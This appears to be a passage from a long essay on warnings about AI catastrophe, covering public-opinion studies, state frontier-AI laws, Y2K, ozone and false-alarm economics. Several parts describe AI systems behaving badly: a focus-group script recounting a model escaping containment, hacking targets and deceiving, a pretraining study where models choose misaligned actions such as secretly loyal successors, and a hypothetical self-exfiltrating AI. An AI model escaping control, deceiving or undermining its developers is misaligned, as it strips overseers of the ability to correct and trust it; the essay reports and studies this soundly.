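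In an earlier round, which listed counterarguments under each argument, three times as many people lowered their estimate as raised it. The numbers were also noisy. Some people saw a control argument that AI might threaten humanity because it could contribute to music production, and they found it more compelling than most of the real arguments. The argument from expert opinion did worst. It gave 5 per cent as an example of the probability experts assign to extinction, while the respondents' own median was 11 per cent, so some may have found it reassuring.

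People who choose to attend a talk on AI risk may change their views more. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event where Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and Kestin put counterarguments to him. Of about 180 attendees, 89 responded both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Newcomers' estimates changed most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it.

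Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the survey, there was no comparison group, and people who have just heard a talk may give the answer they think the speaker wants. The question's wording is still relevant to Schubert's fear that listeners would accept a conditional warning and relax, because respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". They put this conditional risk above one half, and 96 per cent agreed that reducing it should be a global priority. But 93 per cent had agreed before the talk, and nobody measured what they did next.

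Critics also often complain that extinction warnings distract people from the harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this complaint in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about either existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, while a control group read none.

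The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline significant result after correction, but the third and largest experiment found no such drop. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

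This is good evidence that ordinary readers can worry about both. It is weaker evidence about governments, because a survey respondent can raise one rating without lowering another, but a minister can't spend the same day or budget on both dangers. A 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, likewise notes that the experiments don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

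### Whether people act on warnings about AI

Extinction may be a poor theme for getting people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans to find which would make people most likely to take actions such as signing a petition or contacting their representative. Respondents repeatedly saw sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk came last. The method ranks messages against one another, so the extinction messages may still have persuaded some people. The study also didn't measure whether respondents took any action.

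Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle with dangers that they can't connect to their own experience. They discuss an apparent exception, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which affected public opinion by showing a nuclear war. But its audience had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many older people remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. People have no comparable experience of an AI catastrophe, which is a problem for anyone who wants to transfer Dupuy's method from nuclear weapons to AI.

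A real incident can supply some of the missing experience. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups of liberal and conservative Americans, using dials to record their reactions as they listened to scripts. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced the warnings with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked targets including the AI company Hugging Face, and behaved deceptively. After hearing this, people found catastrophic risks plausible in a way they had not before, and many were horrified.

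Focus groups are small, and the second script differed in other ways, such as admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction. But the result fits Dupuy's story about Bergson, who could not believe in war with Germany until it came. It fits Dupuy's remedy less well, because something that had already happened convinced the participants, and nobody told them that the future was fixed.

People who believe a warning do not reliably act on it. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions* reports an experiment with 993 people, about half of whom received information that AI tools could erode children's quantitative skills. This group's beliefs shifted by 0.43 standard deviations, enough to move the average expectation from benefit to harm. Their demand for AI tools for their own children hardly changed, but their support for collective restrictions rose.

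Dupuy would probably say that these parents knew about the danger without believing in it. A simpler explanation is that a parent who gives up the tools alone may put a child at a disadvantage, while a rule that applied to everyone would not. AI companies and governments could be in the same position. If so, giving them a way to stop together would do more good than strengthening each one's belief that a catastrophe is coming.

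Opinion surveys may also be a poor guide to which warnings work, and most experiments on AI warnings measure only attitudes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI chatbots try to change the attitudes and behaviour of 14,779 people. The chatbots raised the share who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, so a few minutes of persuasion can lead to action, at least when the action is easy. But effects on attitudes did not predict effects on behaviour. Giving people more information changed their attitudes, with no sign that it changed what they did.

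### Laws on frontier developers

Some governments have acted since the warnings began. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that train the most advanced AI models, known as frontier developers, to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. In July 2026 Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

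The people who warned of catastrophe can claim some credit for California's law. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, and the causes it lists include a model escaping its developer's control. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, had earlier written a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 sentence about extinction, co-sponsored that bill through its political arm.

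If the warnings helped, it was probably not by rousing the public. Trippenbach and colleagues found that very few people searched the internet for "AI extinction", even after the Center for AI Safety's statement. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. But Trippenbach and colleagues also point out that elites and institutions mostly decide what happens when the public ranks an issue low, so a few dozen scientists and campaigners could have persuaded legislators without the public noticing.

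People don't have to expect extinction to support such laws, either. The Engagious focus groups backed all six policies they heard about, including a "kill switch" and compulsory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. A legislator could vote for audits out of concern about fraud, cyberattacks or harm to children.

The laws are also modest. The signatories of the 2025 statement wanted a prohibition on superintelligence, while the states have required paperwork and audits and imposed fines. Legislators who believed in the catastrophe as Dupuy wants people to would surely have gone further. But the states did take precautions against a merely possible danger, which Dupuy doubts people will do.

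Belief in a warning can also lead to action that no responsible warner wants. In 2026 prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with throwing an incendiary device at Altman's home. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* reports that, according to police, he was carrying an anti-AI document that suggested he was worried about existential threats. One alleged attacker is little evidence of how most people respond. OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, complained that some of the public conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible". Gizmodo thought the complaint hypocritical, because Altman had himself said for years that AI could end the world.

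### Warnings as advertisements

Gizmodo regards the executives' warnings as partly a sales tactic. Someone who claims to have built a machine that could destroy the world is also claiming that it is extraordinarily powerful, and investors may care more about that power than about the danger.

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus extends the charge to people who sincerely wanted to slow AI down. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do most mental tasks people can. Marcus argues that by announcing it was close, the doomers gave AI companies free publicity, helped them grow rich, and helped persuade the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival.

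A warning can have this effect even on someone who takes it seriously. Suppose an official hears that AI will soon be immensely powerful and that nobody will be able to control it. He has a reason to build it quickly if he believes only the first claim, and he may still want to build it if he believes both, because stopping alone would leave the danger in place and hand the power to a rival. Altman reasoned similarly in 2023, when he wrote that a misaligned superintelligence could do grievous harm to the world, and that so could an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence. Jaspers feared something similar about people who are certain of war.

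Marcus's main example is the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones without human control. Pete Hegseth, who ran the Pentagon, turned to OpenAI instead. Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock, who argued that the doomers had treated politicians as game pieces, assuming they would respond sensibly to good arguments, and had not considered what the people running the American government would do with a technology they'd been told was "the hinge of history".

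Marcus says only that hype was "perhaps in part" the reason for Hegseth's aggression, and he cites no testimony that any warning influenced Hegseth. The Pentagon was already using Anthropic's models, so its officials could see for themselves that the models were useful. Companies and investors also had commercial reasons to build AI.

The charge is more convincing for the years before ChatGPT, when few people outside the field took AGI seriously. In a 2023 tweet, Altman said that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was in a good position to know why he and his colleagues had started OpenAI, though he may also have enjoyed teasing a critic.

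Marcus also accuses the doomers of overselling the technology, but their picture of rapidly improving AI has proved closer to the truth than his. In 2025 he wrote that timelines of two to three years did not "even pass the sniff test", because language models miscounted letters and broke the rules of chess. By then AI had reached the standard needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted in 2021, as Kestin and Soares note. Progress has since become even faster. The doomers may still have accelerated AI development, because accurate claims can promote a technology at least as well as exaggerated ones.

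A better reply is that silence would have done harm too. Companies would still have wanted to build powerful AI, and legislators would have heard fewer reasons to restrain them. Nobody can measure whether the warnings have slowed AI more than they have sped it up, but people who give warnings can influence which effect is stronger by saying who has to stop. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups worried that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself, which is the usual argument for racing, but most of them supported a binding international agreement.

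### Stories that AI systems learn from

A prediction that AI will be hostile might also help cause that hostility even if no one believes it. Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing, which includes novels about murderous computers and research papers about deceptive ones. They later instruct the model to act as an AI assistant. If the AI characters in its training text often deceive people, the model may do the same in that role. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

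Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training four versions of a fairly small model from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text with passages about villainous non-human minds and most discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus artificially generated documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total and showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

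The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios and asked it to choose between a good action and a misaligned one. In one scenario, inspired by a passage in "AI 2027", the AI designs its own successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly to its own. The researchers drew some scenarios from articles and podcasts, and wrote the additional documents about similar situations. They drew others from textbooks and wrote no matching documents, to test whether the effects would spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

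| Training text | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The text about AI in a model's training data clearly affected its choices, but the table gives only weak support for blaming people who warn about AI. The extra documents about bad behaviour added six percentage points in the situations they described and nothing in the others. Removing discussion of AI had a larger effect, but the filter took out more than 9 per cent of the main training data, including news and science fiction as well as warnings. The experiment can't show how much of that effect came from removing the warnings.

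AI companies also train their models further before releasing them, to make them helpful and safe. When Tice and colleagues did a simple version of this, the model trained on extra documents about good behaviour kept its advantage. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. Even the model trained on extra documents about bad behaviour did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. However, the result depended on how they added the documents, and some other methods caused a lasting increase in misaligned choices.

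The models had 6.9 billion adjustable parameters, far fewer than the leading models have, and the researchers could not afford to repeat the training to see how much the results varied by chance. The models were tested by choosing between two written options, which shows what a model is inclined to do but not whether it would carry out a long deception. Companies now use more elaborate training, which might weaken or strengthen these effects.

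If the effect holds for the largest models, developers can counter it more easily than writers can. Adding documents about good behaviour worked much better than removing discussion of AI. Most of the benefit remained when the researchers added them only in the last 1 per cent of the initial training, and the models' average scores on tests of general ability fell by only two to four percentage points. A writer who kept quiet about the dangers of AI would remove only a tiny part of the training text and would leave human readers without the warning.

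In many of the documents about good behaviour, the AI considered doing something harmful and then decided against it. In this respect they resemble the prophecy with a watermark that Dupuy had arrived at by 2020. Tice and colleagues think the model trained without discussion of AI did worse partly because it had seen almost no examples of an AI facing such a choice.

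## How to tell a prevented catastrophe from a false alarm

If warnings about AI lead people to take precautions and no catastrophe follows, that outcome alone won't show whether the precautions were necessary, because a false alarm would end the same way. But people rarely take the same precautions everywhere, and many dangers first show up in tests or minor accidents. Investigators can use these differences and early signs to work out what would have happened without the precautions.

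### Two prevention paradoxes

In 1981 the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used the term "prevention paradox" for a different problem, which is that a measure can bring large benefits to a community while offering little to each person who takes part. He estimated that if men ate a healthier diet throughout adult life, about one in 50 would avoid a heart attack, while the other 49 would eat differently every day for 40 years and perhaps get nothing from it.

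Rose's paradox is about motivation. Doctors can count heart attacks in large populations and show that the diet works, but each man still has little reason to give up butter. The later sense, also called the preparedness paradox, is about evidence, because prevention removes the visible signs that it was needed. Both can apply to a vaccine. Most vaccinated children would have survived without it, and parents who have never seen the disease may conclude that the disease was never dangerous.

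### What a quiet outcome can show

Suppose experts issue 200 warnings, and 100 of the dangers are real. If a danger isn't real, no catastrophe occurs. If it is real, a catastrophe occurs 10 per cent of the time when people act and 90 per cent of the time when they don't.

If people act on all 200 warnings, 190 outcomes are quiet, including all 100 false alarms and 90 of the real dangers. Someone who knows only that a particular outcome was quiet should then put the probability that the danger was real at 90 in 190, or 47 per cent. If nobody acts, only 110 outcomes are quiet, and 10 of those involved real dangers, so the probability is 9 per cent. These calculations apply Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

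| What people did | Chance of a quiet outcome if the danger was real | Probability that the danger was real, after a quiet outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 9% |
| Something with an even chance of working | 50% | 33% |
| Something that usually works | 90% | 47% |
| Something that always works | 100% | 50% |

Anyone judging an old warning should first ask whether people did anything that could have prevented the catastrophe. If they did, the fact that it didn't happen hardly counts against the warning, but it counts heavily if they did nothing or took precautions that couldn't have helped.

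In every row of the table, a quiet outcome leaves the probability that the danger was real at or below the initial 50 per cent. Even with perfect prevention it stays at 50 per cent, so a warner cannot cite the quiet outcome as proof of success. Evidence that the danger was real has to come from elsewhere.

A second country can supply some evidence. Suppose it faced the same danger, did nothing and also had a quiet outcome. If luck in one country is independent of luck in the other, the probability that the danger was real falls from 47 to 8 per cent. If historians later discover that the second country had taken equally good precautions, the probability rises back to 45 per cent. Italy has usually been the second country in the long argument over the Y2K computer bug.

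### The millennium bug

In the 1960s, when computer storage was expensive, programmers often recorded years with two digits, so a computer might later mistake 2000 for 1900. By the late 1990s, many experts feared that banks, power stations and hospitals would all have failures on the same night. The United States spent an estimated $100 billion on preparations. Hundreds of faults appeared in January 2000, but almost all were minor.

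Two months after the date change, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem declared in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that the crisis had been averted and the spending justified. Quiggin, an Australian economist who had publicly doubted the danger beforehand, concluded in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money had been wasted.

The best evidence that the danger was real came from engineers who set clocks forward, which showed directly what an unrepaired system would do. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) collects examples. Thomas had led international Y2K work at the consultancy Deloitte, so he had a reputation to defend too. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at one of its car plants to 31 December 1999, and the security system stopped letting anyone in or out. The next year a Swedish utility tried the same thing at a nuclear plant, and the computers shut down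 the reactor.

The repairs did not fix every fault. In January 2000, a laboratory system used in nine British hospitals began to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women. More than 150 women received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome, and some who should have been told they were at high risk were told instead that they needed no further tests.

But a few alarming failures don't show how common such failures would have been. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates, of which about 4 per cent, or roughly three, had a problem with the year 2000. Kraft had good reason to find them, because a faulty controller could leave food undercooked, but a fault rate that low falls far short of what would cause industrial society to collapse.

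The most frightening predictions were about embedded chips, the small processors inside machines such as lifts and pumps, because nobody could have replaced them all in time. In late 1998 experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of these chips to fail. According to the Senate committee, after testing in the last months of 1999 the forecast fell to 0.001 per cent, at least 2,000 times lower. This part of the warning was a false alarm, and experts knew it before 2000 began.

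Quiggin argues mainly from the places that did little to prepare for Y2K. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the bug was. A British task force advised travellers to stay away from Italy for five weeks around New Year. Little went wrong in Italy, or in the many schools and small businesses that had made no preparations.

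Defenders of the spending reply that Italy did more than people think. Critics often put the Italian government's spending at £1.6 million, but Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* reported that this covered only the running costs of the co-ordinating body. Thomas cites an international comparison of spending per telephone line, a rough measure of how much technology each country had. Italy spent $97 per line, about half the $195 spent in the United States.

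That comparison overstates Italy's spending relative to America's because it covers only 1999. It uses a figure of $34 billion for American spending that year, based on data from the research company IDC, which estimated the American total at $134 billion. Italy started late, so it probably did a much larger share of its work in the final year than the United States did.

The late start may also explain why Italy could spend less. Thomas says the cost of repairing a line of code fell from a dollar or two in 1996 to a few pennies, as programmers developed automatic tools. Suppliers had also corrected many of their products by then. Quiggin answers that if waiting was so cheap, Australia should have waited too. This is a fair point about Australia, but not every country could have waited, because someone had to pay for the tools the latecomers used.

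Another reply is that the low spenders depended less on computers. Barton reported in the *New Zealand Herald* that IDC blamed hype for $70 billion of unnecessary spending worldwide. The head of New Zealand's Y2K commission objected that IDC drew its conclusions from countries such as Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam. Quiggin thinks this reply is absurd for Italy, which had computers everywhere. He adds that countries with older equipment should have had more trouble, because the fault was most common in old mainframes.

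The defenders have more trouble explaining the small businesses. An American presidential council suggested that small firms had quickly fixed their faults without telling anyone. It noted that over 70 per cent of companies in surveys had already had Y2K faults before the date, and that the public had noticed almost none of them. Quiggin took this as support for his earlier advice to fix most systems only after a fault appeared.

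The evidence supports different verdicts on different Y2K warnings. Repairs to large date-dependent systems prevented failures, some of which would have been serious. The warnings about embedded chips and small businesses were mostly false alarms. Quiggin, writing 25 years later in *Y2K*, says that hardly anyone has changed their mind and that almost nobody ever evaluated the spending properly. But in reply to readers, he agreed that the repairs had been a success in big organisations with critical systems. Some of the disagreement has lasted because people still argue about Y2K as if it had been a single prediction.

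The historian Zachary Loeb (2026) compares Y2K with AI in *New Initials, Old Issues*. He calls Y2K a challenge "successfully met", without discussing Italy or the chips, but is more interested in how the problem arose. Standards that American bodies issued in 1968 and 1971 allowed two-digit years, which saved storage. The computer scientist Robert Bemer urged extreme caution in 1971, but few people listened until the 1990s, when even people who never touched a computer depended on computers for electricity and banking. Loeb thinks people should pay less attention to AI doomsday scenarios and more to the way AI is entering the same kinds of infrastructure. He accepts that we can't tell from Y2K whether AI will end the world.

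Y2K was unusually easy to investigate because investigators knew the fault and the date, and could rehearse the event by setting clocks forward. Someone who shares Loeb's worry about AI in infrastructure could run a similar test by switching off a bank's AI systems for a day and recording what stops working. Researchers can't rehearse the arrival of superintelligence. They can put today's models in simulated situations and watch what they do, but good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the model can tell it is being tested.

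### The ozone layer

Atmospheric scientists couldn't test the loss of the ozone layer by experiment, so they simulated it. In 2009 a team led by Paul Newman of NASA published a computer model of a world without the Montreal Protocol. In the model, production of CFCs, the ozone-destroying chemicals once common in fridges and spray cans, kept growing by 3 per cent a year. By 2065 two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone, and in cities as far north as Washington the summer sun could burn skin in about five minutes.

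Anyone can write a simulation that ends in catastrophe, so this one is only as convincing as the evidence for its chemistry. That evidence is strong. Chemists proposed in 1974 that CFCs would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, instruments on a research aircraft flown into the hole showed that ozone fell sharply where a reactive form of chlorine rose. After governments restricted CFCs, their concentration in the air stopped growing and then slowly fell, and the hole has since shown signs of healing.

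A critic told Alex Tabarrok of Marginal Revolution that the ozone scare was exaggerated, but this ignored damage that had already happened. Prevention kept the damage from getting much worse, and plenty of evidence of its cause remained.

The assumption of 3 per cent growth is easier to question. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Other countries might have acted without a treaty, or companies might have found cheaper substitutes. So the evidence that the danger was real is stronger than the evidence that the Montreal Protocol alone averted it.

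Nobody can check a conditional forecast for the response that people didn't choose. The ozone case also partly answers this difficulty. If scientists have tested each step of the mechanism separately, they can have good grounds for a forecast about a world that never existed. Nobody has an equally well-tested account of how a superintelligent AI would behave.

### The deepfake elections of 2024

More than 60 countries held national elections in 2024, and many experts feared that a flood of deepfakes (realistic fake images, video and audio made with AI) would mislead voters. In February, 20 technology companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord promising to help detect and label deceptive AI content about elections. Some deepfakes did appear. In January, voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the state's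 primary. But there were far fewer deepfakes than many experts had feared. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation on elections, politics and social issues that its fact-checkers had identified during the major elections.

The companies could say that their precautions had worked. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused about 250,000 requests for images of the American candidates in the month before the election. This shows that the company acted, but many of those requests were probably jokes, and anyone ChatGPT refused could download a free image generator and run it without restrictions. The social network X had signed the accord, yet in August it offered its users an image generator that readily drew the candidates in compromising situations.

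These tools offer the same kind of comparison that Italy did in the Y2K debate. If the careful companies had been preventing a flood of misinformation, it should have come from the tools that had few safeguards. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes from that year's elections and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They thought people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI, and concluded that misinformation is limited by the demand for it, not the difficulty of making it.

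Overestimation is therefore a better explanation than the pledges, at least for why fakes didn't swamp the elections as feared. The evidence is incomplete, because researchers can't count fakes shared in private messages. It is also a weak guide to later elections, since AI-generated video has become far more convincing since 2024, and a warning that came too early could still turn out to be right.

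### Why voters don't reward prevention

Even when good evidence exists, voters may not reward the politicians who acted on a warning. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential votes in about 3,000 American counties from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government spent more on relief after disasters. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person predicted a gain of about 0.8 percentage points, and each extra vote cost roughly $27,000.

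Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, had no detectable effect on votes. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar prevented about $15 of future damage. Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Tabarrok thinks prevention goes unrewarded because its success is invisible, and cites Healy and Malhotra's study in support. Healy and Malhotra mention that explanation, but their tests supported a different one. Voters rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, for instance as compensation for lost crops. Money for clearing a whole town's debris won no votes, although everyone in the town could see the result.

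Voters may therefore ignore a benefit because they share it with everyone else, even when they can see it. This explanation is closer to Rose's paradox than to Tabarrok's, though invisibility may also matter. Healy and Malhotra could not measure precisely how voters respond when individuals receive money to prepare for a disaster, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

Voters may also not know what politicians have done. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 Americans and found that 69 per cent would put disaster prevention ahead of relief, while 20 per cent would do the opposite. Clear majorities favoured prevention even among Trump voters and people who distrusted the government. Respondents also preferred hypothetical governors who had spent more on it. In actual elections, measures to fund prevention passed about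 as often as other ballot measures.

The survey and the voting data are compatible because the survey told people what the governor had spent. In real life, relief follows a widely reported disaster, but few people hear about a new drainage scheme. Gilens and colleagues also cite evidence that state legislators underestimate how much their constituents care about prevention, which gives them little reason to publicize it.

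Neither study shows how people judge a costly warning after nothing has happened, which is what Tabarrok's paradox is about. Someone may favour prevention in general and still feel cheated when a particular disaster doesn't happen.

In Marginal Revolution's *Pandemic Preparation Without Romance* (2025), Tabarrok assumes that voters are short-sighted and politicians fear blame, and looks for measures that could work anyway, such as testing sewage for viruses. He doesn't mention that sewage testing would also make a success easier to see. If health officials stop an outbreak early, the sewage records will show that the virus had arrived.

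Y2K also shows that incentives can favour too much caution. Quiggin points out that a manager who proposed waiting for faults to appear would have got little credit for saving money, but would have been blamed if an important system had failed. A manager who ordered a full programme of repairs was safe, since a quiet New Year could be put down to the repairs. The threat of lawsuits, especially in the United States, made caution more attractive. Those managers were spending their employers' money to protect themselves. An AI company that delays a product to make it safer pays for the delay itself, while most of the benefit goes to other people, so it is more likely to do too little.

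### When "it worked" is only an excuse

Anyone whose prediction fails can use the manager's excuse. Unintended Consequences' *The Self-Defeating Prophecy (and How it Works)* gives the example of a small American religious group, led by Dorothy Martin, that expected the world to end on 21 December 1954. When it didn't, the group announced that its members had spread so much light by sitting up all night that God had spared the world. As the article points out, nobody can disprove this.

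But the group had not said beforehand that sitting up would help. Its members had expected a flying saucer to rescue them from a flood that would drown everyone else. After no flood came, they decided that sitting up had prevented it.

The biologist Paul Ehrlich defended a more respectable prediction in a similar way. In *The Population Bomb* (1968) he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines did kill people in that decade, but far fewer than he had predicted, largely because farmers grew much more food. According to Unintended Consequences, he later suggested that his warning might have helped to bring about the solution. Perhaps it did, but he had already ruled out that defence by writing that the famines would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now".

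If a warner can claim to be right whether or not the catastrophe happens, the claim is unfalsifiable. Sceptics can make their position unfalsifiable too, by saying that the danger was imaginary whenever no disaster happens and that nobody could have foreseen it whenever one does.

A warner who wants to claim later that her warning worked therefore has to commit herself beforehand. She should say what will happen, by when, and how bad it will be, so that nobody can later confuse a failed reactor with a failed bus-ticket machine. She should also name the response she thinks would prevent it. Naming responses that would be too weak is just as important, because otherwise she can credit whatever people happen to have done.

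She also needs to say what evidence of the danger people should expect even if prevention succeeds, such as failed tests, minor accidents, near misses or trouble in places that ignored the warning. If none of it turns up, she should admit that the danger was probably smaller than she thought.

Suppose a researcher warns in 2026 that, unless governments require independent security audits, an AI system will copy itself out of its developer's control by the end of 2030 and take more than a week to shut down. The researcher adds that laws that only require companies to report incidents will not be enough. The researcher also predicts that, if governments do require audits, the auditors will find several systems that try to escape in realistic tests.

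If governments pass only reporting laws and no system escapes by the deadline, she was wrong and can't credit the laws. If they require audits and the auditors find and fix the dangerous systems she described, she has a good claim to have helped prevent an escape. If the auditors look hard and find no dangerous systems or escape attempts, the lack of attempts contradicts her, though the lack of an escape does not. She would do well to let someone else decide whether the audits met her standard, since she will be tempted to call them adequate if no system escapes and inadequate if one does.

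Unintended Consequences recommends writing predictions down and betting on them. Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out, but people can bet on smaller events that are expected to come first. This only helps with dangers that have warning signs. A warner who believes that AI will behave well until it can take over should say so in advance and accept that people will have less evidence by which to judge her theory.

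Few warnings meet all these conditions. Bemer came close in 1979, when he wrote that programs which dropped the first two digits of the year might fail in 2000. He named the fault and the date, and the remedy was obvious, but he didn't say how much damage to expect. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares clearly describe the catastrophe and the response that would prevent it. But their central claim implies nothing about what people would see under a lasting ban, apart from their own survival. If governments banned superintelligence and fifty years passed without a catastrophe, that would fit both their warning and the view that the ban was unnecessary.

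## What unfulfilled warnings do to credibility

People will take less than fifty years to judge those who warn about AI, because companies keep releasing new models, and each one that does no great harm gives sceptics a reason to ignore the next warning. In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy cries "Wolf!" so often that nobody comes when a wolf appears. The boy was lying, but honest people raise false alarms too, and researchers who study weather forecasts have worked out how many false alarms are worth raising.

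### How many false alarms to accept

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, put modern prices on the fable. If six villagers each give up an hour's work worth $10 to run to the boy's aid, responding costs them $60. If they stay at home and there is a wolf, they lose three sheep worth $200 each, or $600. The boy should therefore call them whenever he thinks the probability of a wolf is above 60/600, or 10 per cent. In general, a warning is worth giving when the probability of the danger exceeds C/L, the cost of responding divided by the loss that a response would avoid. If the boy always called at just over 10 per cent, he would be right to call each time, even though about nine in ten of his calls would be false alarms.

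Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, uses a more extreme ratio. If losing the flock is a hundred times as bad as a wasted trip, the villagers should accept up to 99 false alarms to stop one attack. She thinks people hold AI researchers to a much stricter standard. Several people have asked her whether safety researchers "cried wolf" about some earlier GPT model, as if a single unfulfilled warning would disgrace them.

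One reader replied that the shepherd has more to lose from a wolf than his neighbours do, relative to the trouble of a trip up the hill. If an attack would be a hundred times as bad as the trip for him but only ten times as bad for them, a 5 per cent chance of a wolf justifies a warning from him but not a response from them. They will reasonably stop coming long before he wants them to. With AI, people differ more in how much a response would harm them than in how much a catastrophe would. Everyone would die in an extinction, but a ban on advanced AI would destroy some companies' business and harm most safety researchers much less.

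The simple rule also assumes that responding always works. If running up the hill saves the sheep only half the time, the threshold doubles to 20 per cent. Someone who calls for a ban on superintelligence therefore needs to say how likely the ban is to work, as well as how likely the catastrophe is without it. And when the possible loss is human extinction, C/L is so close to zero that, under the rule, people should respond to almost anyone who predicts it. Governments can't respond to every such warning, so they have to compare the dangers with one another.

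Roulston and Smith then assume that false alarms make the villagers less likely to respond. In one of their cases, responding costs a hundredth of the loss, so under the simple rule forecasters should warn when the probability reaches 1 per cent. But at that threshold only about 40 per cent of people respond. If forecasters warn only when the probability is at least 30 per cent, about 79 per cent respond and the average cost falls by half, even though many real dangers now go without a warning. This works when confident forecasts are fairly common. When they are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold reduces the average cost by less than 5 per cent, because forecasters hardly ever warn. Unprecedented dangers are probably closer to this second case.

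Roulston and Smith would prefer forecasters to announce the probability and let listeners compare it with their own costs and losses. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* describes how this could go wrong. The villagers hear "5% chance" as "there is a wolf", find none and call the boy an alarmist. By his third warning nobody comes, and the wolf eats them all.

The villagers gave up on the boy much too early. If each of his warnings really had a 5 per cent chance of coming true, independently of the others, there would be a 36 per cent chance that twenty in a row came to nothing. That chance would fall below 5 per cent only after about 59 warnings, and the villagers should not seriously doubt his figure until then. If he had said "90 per cent" each time, they should doubt it after two failures.

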